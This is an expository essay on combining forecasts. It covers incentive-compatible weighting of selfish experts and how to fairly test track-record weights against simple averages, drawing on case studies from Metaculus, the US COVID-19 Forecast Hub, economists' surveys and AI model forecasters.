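A scoring rule that rewards honesty when sources are paid by score may not do so when the score sets their weights. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies sources that want as much weight as possible. It shows that they do best by reporting honestly only if the factor that multiplies a source's weight is itself a proper score.

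Bayes' rule fails this test, although it is based on the logarithmic score. It multiplies a source's weight by the probability the source gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. Suppose the combined forecast is 65%, and a source with a small weight believes 80%. Reporting 80% increases its weight by 10% on average, while claiming 100% increases it by 23% on average but carries a 20% chance of losing all of it. Kelly traders avoid this gamble because they maximise the long-run growth of their wealth instead of its expected value after the next bet.

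The exponential update has a milder version of the same problem when it uses the Brier score. With a learning rate of 1, a source that believes 80% has to report about 90% to maximise its expected weight before rescaling. With a learning rate of 0.1, its best report is about 81%. Slow updating therefore keeps sources nearly honest, but the system takes longer to find the good ones.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues found a rule that avoids the distortion in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020):

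new weight = old weight × (1 + η × (weighted average loss of all sources − own loss))

The weights still add up to one without rescaling. If the loss is the Brier score, a source's expected new weight falls linearly as its own expected loss rises, so an honest forecast gives it the highest expected weight. Suppose two sources with equal weights forecast 80% and 50%, and the event happens. Their losses are 0.04 and 0.25, averaging 0.145. With η at ½, the first source's weight rises to 53%, compared with 62% under Bayes' rule.

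This rule still keeps average regret close to zero in the long run. In tests on forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, its regret was comparable to that of standard methods. However, the proof that sources will be honest assumes they care only about their weight after the next outcome. A source that plans further ahead might do better by misleading the others first.

Some goals are incompatible with honest reporting. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also consider a forecaster who wants to minimise the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, |p − x|. This isn't a proper score, because a source that believes 80% does best by reporting 100%. They prove that when sources are selfish, no rule can guarantee that average regret on this measure will shrink to zero.

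All these results assume that sources can't affect the outcome and want only weight. Many people on Community Notes care more about whether a particular note appears. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had become Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it, and it lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the investigators found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another. Because the note already had a status, ratings prompted by the appeal could affect it without counting towards the raters' helpfulness scores, unless its status later switched to Not Helpful.

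## Testing the weights against a simple average

A weighted forecast may not beat a plain average even when the sources are honest, the records are long and the formula is sound, so it has to be tested. The test is easy to get wrong, because almost any weights look good on the outcomes used to set them. Cooke's weights, for example, lost most of their advantage over equal weights on new questions.

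### What a fair test requires

A researcher has to fix the weights before seeing the outcomes, along with every choice behind them, such as how many months of history to use. Statisticians call this out-of-sample testing. A researcher who tries 20 versions of a rule and reports the best one has used the outcomes to choose it, even if each version set its weights using only earlier data.

The strongest test is to publish the weighting rule and wait for new outcomes. A quicker test applies the rule to past forecasts, using only what forecasters could have known on each date. This is difficult because recorded outcomes can change. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) used official counts that sometimes changed substantially after publication. They warn that a rule that sets its weights from revised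 counts can have a large advantage over the same rule running in real time.

The test has to score every rule on the same questions, and the benchmarks should include the median as well as the mean. Suppose four teams forecast 90, 100, 105 and 110 deaths next week, and a software error makes a fifth team forecast 5,000. The mean is 1,081 and the median is 105. A weighted rule that ignores the fifth team would easily beat the mean, but so would the median, which needs no track records.

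If the weighted rule also moves its forecasts away from 50%, the simple average should get the same adjustment, because that adjustment can improve accuracy without any weighting. In *AIA Forecaster*, a simple average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140 on one set of questions. Multiplying the log-odds of the average by √3, which turns 70% into 81%, improved the score by almost 6%, to 0.1076.

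The test results should include the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. Suppose one rule's Brier score is better by 0.005 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions. With 100 independent questions, the standard error is 0.005, as large as the difference itself. It takes 400 questions to make the difference twice its standard error.

The comparison needs far fewer questions when both rules are scored on the same ones. Each rule's own score might have a standard deviation of 0.2, mostly because some questions are harder than others. If the two rules were scored on separate sets of questions, that variation would not cancel out, and each rule would need 12,800 questions for the same precision.

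### Why estimated weights often lose

Suppose two sources are unbiased and make independent errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the first source has a weight of w, the variance of the combined error is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)² = 0.6 + 2.5(w − 0.6)²

| Weight on the better source | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 0.625 |
| 0.6 (best weights) | 0.600 |
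| 0.7 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.700 |

Although the second source's error variance is 50% higher than the first's, the best weights reduce the combined variance by only 4% compared with a simple average. Giving the first source a weight of 0.7 instead of the optimal 0.6 eliminates that gain.

Estimating the weight that precisely takes a fair amount of data. If the errors follow a bell curve and the weights come from n past outcomes, the estimated weight is typically off by about 0.48/√n, which adds about 0.58/n to the variance. With ten outcomes, the added variance is more than twice the possible gain. Estimated weights perform as well as equal weights at about 23 outcomes, and with 100 they achieve about three quarters of the possible gain.

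A larger difference in skill is much easier to exploit. With error variances of 1 and 4, like those of the two rainfall models discussed earlier, the best weights reduce the combined variance by 36% relative to a simple average, and weights estimated from just ten outcomes achieve almost nine tenths of that reduction.

Estimation error explains much of the forecast combination puzzle. The best weights can't do worse than equal weights, because equal weights are one of the options, but in practice forecasters have to estimate the best weights. Equal weights may be slightly wrong, but they contain no estimation error. Ray and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this error is most troublesome when the data are noisy.

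Changes in skill can also make weighting worse than a simple average. Suppose someone correctly sets the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, and then the two sources swap levels of skill. The variance rises to 0.700, which is 0.075 higher than with equal weights. When the weights were correct, the variance was only 0.025 lower than with equal weights, so they have to favour the better source more than three quarters of the time to beat equal weights on average.

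### Reputation weights and elite crowds on Metaculus

Metaculus used to publish two combined forecasts. The Community Prediction was a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts but ignored track records. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good reputations and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Newcomers started with a reputation of −0.5, and each resolved question changed it according to how many points they earned relative to other users.

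Averaged over the whole time questions were open, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.122, against 0.127 for the Community Prediction. This improvement of about 4% doesn't show that the reputation weights helped. The push towards the extremes could account for all of it, since the same kind of push improved the AI system's average by almost 6%. Metaculus has since withdrawn the Metaculus Prediction.

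The gap was much larger on questions about AI, where the scores were 0.168 and 0.237. However, only about 50 AI questions had resolved by March 2023, and some of them probably depended on the same trends. Metaculus also calculated that its latest algorithm, using later calibration data, would have scored 0.146 on those questions, noticeably better than the 0.168 the algorithm achieved at the time. Part of the difference may come from improvements to the algorithm, but it also shows how much testing with later data can exaggerate accuracy.

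A simpler way to use reputations is to keep only the best forecasters. Metaculus has 1,033 yes/no questions on which this was easy to test, each with at least 50 forecasters. The test ranked people by their reputation before each question opened, and compared the median forecast of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 with the median of everyone else:

- The top five always did worse than everyone else combined.
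- The top ten did better on questions with few forecasters and worse on questions with many.
- Groups of 20 or more did better on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no elite group did better on questions with more than 200.

No elite group clearly beat the full crowd, which included the elite forecasters. Leaving out the people with the worst reputations also made the crowd slightly less accurate. Reputation did reflect skill, because elite groups did much better than randomly chosen groups of the same size. But having better forecasters didn't make up for having far fewer of them.

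Some features of this test favoured large crowds. It scored forecasts over the whole life of a question, and a small group's forecasts are more likely to go out of date. Some users may also have had low reputations because they were new, not because they were bad forecasters. Mannes and colleagues, whose work favours small groups of good judges, found across 90 data sets that a select crowd was slightly better than the whole crowd.

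### Epidemic forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides one of the best tests because its researchers chose their rules in advance and kept them unchanged for ten months. From 2020, the Hub collected forecasts from universities, companies and government teams, which predicted cases and deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, based official communications on the Hub's combined forecasts.

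Ray and colleagues compared equal weights with weights based on past accuracy. Each team gave a range of possible figures with probabilities attached, and the researchers scored it with a proper score for such forecasts. They compared teams only on forecasts that both had made, and rescaled the results so that a simple baseline scored 1 and lower scores were better. The baseline expected the latest weekly figure to continue. The weighted rule then worked like this:

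1. Score every team on the previous 12 weeks and keep the best ten.
2. Give each team a weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative score).
3. Choose the θ that would have worked best over those 12 weeks.
4. Take the weighted median, which is the point where half of the total weight lies below.

If θ is zero, the ten teams have equal weights. Suppose three teams have relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If θ is 2, their weights are 47%, 32% and 21%. If θ is 5, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

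While the researchers were developing the rules, up to April 2021, weighting was better on average than the equal-weight median. They then fixed the rules and tested them from May 2021 to March 2022. The weighted median was better for deaths, beating the equal-weight median nearly every week. For cases, despite the good results during development, it was worse by an average of about 2,400 on a score measured in weekly cases.

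Weighting case forecasts was a problem because the best teams didn't stay the best. In July 2021, only one team predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. The rule gave it more weight, but the team kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with another team during the Omicron wave in January 2022. Outcomes took up to four weeks to arrive, so the rule raised these teams' weights just as they became less accurate.

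Deaths were easier to forecast because a rise in cases gives advance warning of them. A few teams forecast deaths well throughout, and the rule selected them. The difference between deaths and cases depended on whether the teams with the most weight remained accurate. Turnover doesn't explain it, since 34 different teams passed through the top ten for deaths and 31 for cases.

In Europe, the same rules did worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. About half of the teams there forecast only a few countries, so when the rule picked the ten best teams overall, many countries were left with forecasts from only a few of them. Ray and colleagues suspect that keeping all the teams, or setting separate weights for groups of countries, would have helped, but they deliberately didn't try either on the test data.

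### Retail sales and the economy

Su and colleagues compared weighting rules on two groups of forecasters. The first was a fixed group of leading teams from a competition to forecast Walmart's sales. The researchers used 21 days of forecasts to set the weights and the next seven days to test them. The second was the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which economists join and leave over time. That test covered every quarter from 2000 to mid-2025.

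The table shows how much each rule reduced the typical error compared with a plain average. Negative figures mean the plain average was better.

| Rule | Walmart sales (15 teams) | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights | 1.0% | −0.3% | 4.2% | −3.7% |
| Equal average of positive contributors | 0.9% | −1.1% | −48.3% | −5.0% |
| Weights assuming one correlation for all pairs | 2.3% | −0.5% | −0.4% | −2.2% |
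| Regression on past outcomes | −166% | −72% | −67% | −43% |
| Past accuracy and current forecasts together | 4.5% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

The first three rules, which use only past performance, all beat the plain average on Walmart sales but lost to it in eight of nine comparisons on the economists' forecasts. Su and colleagues suggest that the changing membership made past performance less reliable. Differences of less than 1% could easily be chance, but the 48% loss on unemployment is less likely to be. The error measure gives large misses a lot of influence, and the period includes spring 2020, when unemployment jumped, so one or two quarters may explain most of that loss.

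The regression failed because it had too little data for the number of weights. With 20 Walmart teams, it estimated 20 weights from 21 days, and its typical error was 6.5 times that of the plain average. Choosing only the most accurate team so far for each sales series also had larger errors than the plain average, by 13% with 15 teams.

One flaw in the Walmart test is that the researchers chose the teams from the competition's leaderboard, which ranked them partly on the days used for testing. Every rule used the same unusually good teams, so this selection doesn't explain why one rule beat another. But someone choosing teams in advance would probably have had a weaker and more varied group.

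The last rule in the table is Su and colleagues' own. In its simplest form, it chooses the weights that minimise

Σ wᵢ²(forecastᵢ − average forecast)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the weight that source i would get from past performance alone, and λ sets how much past performance counts. The first part of the formula penalises forecasts that are far from the crowd, and the second penalises departures from the historical weights.

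For example, three economists forecast inflation of 1%, 2% and 6%, and their historical weights are 20%, 20% and 60%. The historical weights give a combined forecast of 4.2%, and the first part of the formula alone gives 2.1%. With λ at 3, the weights are 27%, 47% and 26%, and the forecast is 2.8%. The 6% forecast still affects the result because the third economist has a good record, but it doesn't dominate.

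The researchers averaged six versions of this rule and chose each λ by testing it on earlier periods. The improvement over the plain average was statistically significant for unemployment and inflation, but less clear for GDP growth, where the one-sided p-value was 0.078. These gains can't be attributed to track records alone, because the rule also gives less weight to unusual forecasts.

### AI forecasters

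Peng and colleagues tested 1,121 pairs of AI models on questions from ForecastBench. Learned weights gave a better Brier score than a plain average for 949 of the pairs, or 85%. They also beat both members of the pair 96% of the time, compared with 66% for the plain average. This is the most favourable result for weighting among the tests described here, but it has several weaknesses.

Most importantly, the weights didn't have to add up to one. The learned weights were 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.14 for Mistral Large, so if both models gave an event a 60% chance, the combined forecast was about 40%. This lower forecast corrected for the models' probabilities being generally too high, which doesn't require knowing which model is better.

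The learned weights for some newer models were much closer to those of a plain average. In one group, they were 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.59 for GPT-5 Mini.

Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting individual models could explain their results. In each of 16 groups of models, they corrected the probabilities of every model except the strongest. The best corrected model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 groups, while the best pair with learned weights did so in 11. Combining models therefore seems to help beyond correction alone. But the researchers picked the best pairs using the test scores, and this check doesn't separate the benefit of unequal weights from that of combining. A more direct test would correct the plain average in the same way and compare it with the weighted forecast.

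The researchers also divided the questions into training and test sets at random instead of by date, so a later outcome could help set the weights for an earlier forecast, and closely related questions could appear in both sets. The 1,121 pairs share models and questions, so they are far from independent tests.

AIA Forecaster averages ten forecasts from separate runs of the same system. Their average, median and trimmed mean scored 0.1140, 0.1138 and 0.1142, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. No run has a better track record than another, so equal weights are the natural choice. AIA Forecaster is sometimes cited as evidence for simple averaging, but these results can't show whether weights would help with ten different systems.

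The same report has a more relevant test, which combines the AI system's forecast with a prediction market's price. On 1,610 questions from active markets, the best weights were about a third for the AI system and two thirds for the market. The combination scored 0.106, better than the market (0.111) or the AI system (0.126) alone. On market questions from ForecastBench, the AI system got 87% of the weight, but the combination scored 0.079, worse than the AI system alone (0.075). The 95% confidence interval for that weight ran from 42% to 100%, a range that includes both equal weights and ignoring the market. The test doesn't include a score for a plain average of the two.

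Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. They registered the predictions while the projects were still raising funds. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the final results, and the best of three investors had 0.45. Averaging their predictions gave 0.67, and combining all the models also did worse than Gemini alone. Averaging the two best models gave 0.77, but the gain over Gemini was not statistically significant.

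Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the best model beats simple averaging for this task. But they identified the best model only after seeing the results, so nobody could have chosen it in advance on that basis. Model rankings in the first contest correlated at 0.54 with those in a second contest of 26 projects, so a track record would have been somewhat useful. A fair test would set the weights using the first contest, then compare the weighted average with a simple average on the second.

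The choice of score also affects who seems worth following. A group of 346 managers had a rank correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.45 for the best investor. But the five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's picks raised 50%. Someone who wanted to find a few big successes would have done better to follow the managers. Weights should be based on the same measure of success that will be used to judge the combined forecast.

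### What separates the successes from the failures

The contrast between the Walmart teams and the economists suggests that stable membership helps, but the sources' relative skill also has to be stable. The COVID-19 teams with the best recent forecasts of deaths usually kept doing well, while those with the best recent forecasts of cases often didn't. Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week, and found that one week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's.

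Weighting helps more when skill varies widely. With the top five Walmart teams, inverse-variance weights reduced the error by 0.2%. The gain was 1.0% with 15 teams and 1.7% with 50, because the larger groups included weaker teams whose influence the weights could reduce.

Estimating more weights takes more resolved questions, and questions with related outcomes provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A team that made weekly forecasts for 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, would have around 2,400 scores after twelve weeks. But the states were going through the same waves, so a team could look excellent on thousands of forecasts because it had called one turning point correctly.

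Combining sources helps more when their errors are weakly correlated. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, if the errors are independent, the best weights reduce the variance to 0.600, compared with 1 for the better source alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 96% and 4%, and the variance is 0.999, almost the same as using only the better source.

Inverse-variance weights would stay at 60% and 40%. They give a variance of 1.070, compared with 1.115 for equal weights, which is only about two fifths of the possible gain. Many AI models also make highly correlated judgments. In the Kickstarter contest, rankings by most versions of GPT-5 had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with each other.

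### Moving part of the way from equal weights

The usual compromise is to start with equal weights and move only part of the way towards the estimated ones. With m sources, the formula is

weight = 1/m + f × (estimated weight − 1/m)

The weights are equal when f is 0 and match the estimated weights when f is 1. This is similar to shrinking estimates of individual skill, but it acts directly on the weights.

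In the example with two independent sources, the best f is d²/(d² + s²). Here d is the distance between the equal weight and the best weight, which is 0.1, and s is the typical error in the estimated weight. The results for different amounts of data are roughly:

| Past outcomes | Variance with equal weights | Variance with estimated weights | Best f | Variance with partial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
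| 10 | 0.625 | 0.658 | 30% | 0.617 |
| 23 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50% | 0.613 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 0.606 | 81% | 0.605 |

With ten outcomes, the estimated weights do worse than equal weights, but moving 30% of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones does better than either. With 100 outcomes, the compromise makes little difference. In practice nobody knows d, so forecasters have to choose f by testing several values on earlier periods.

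Choosing f or θ from past data protects against noisy estimates, but not against a sudden change in which sources are best. In the COVID-19 rule, the researchers updated θ, a setting similar to f, every week. The rule still did badly on cases, because the same 12 weeks that made a team look good also made large weights look good.

Capping each source's weight gives some protection against that. Ray and colleagues tried caps between 10% and 100% on the ten best teams. For cases, caps of about 20% or 30% greatly improved the average score, mainly near the peaks of waves, when the rule would otherwise have relied heavily on one team. For deaths, a cap of 30% or more made little difference, because the rule rarely gave any team that much weight. A cap of 10%, which makes all ten weights equal, didn't help with either.

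The Hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022. The researchers had tested the caps on past waves after seeing where the original rule failed, so the results probably overstate how much a cap would help in a new wave.
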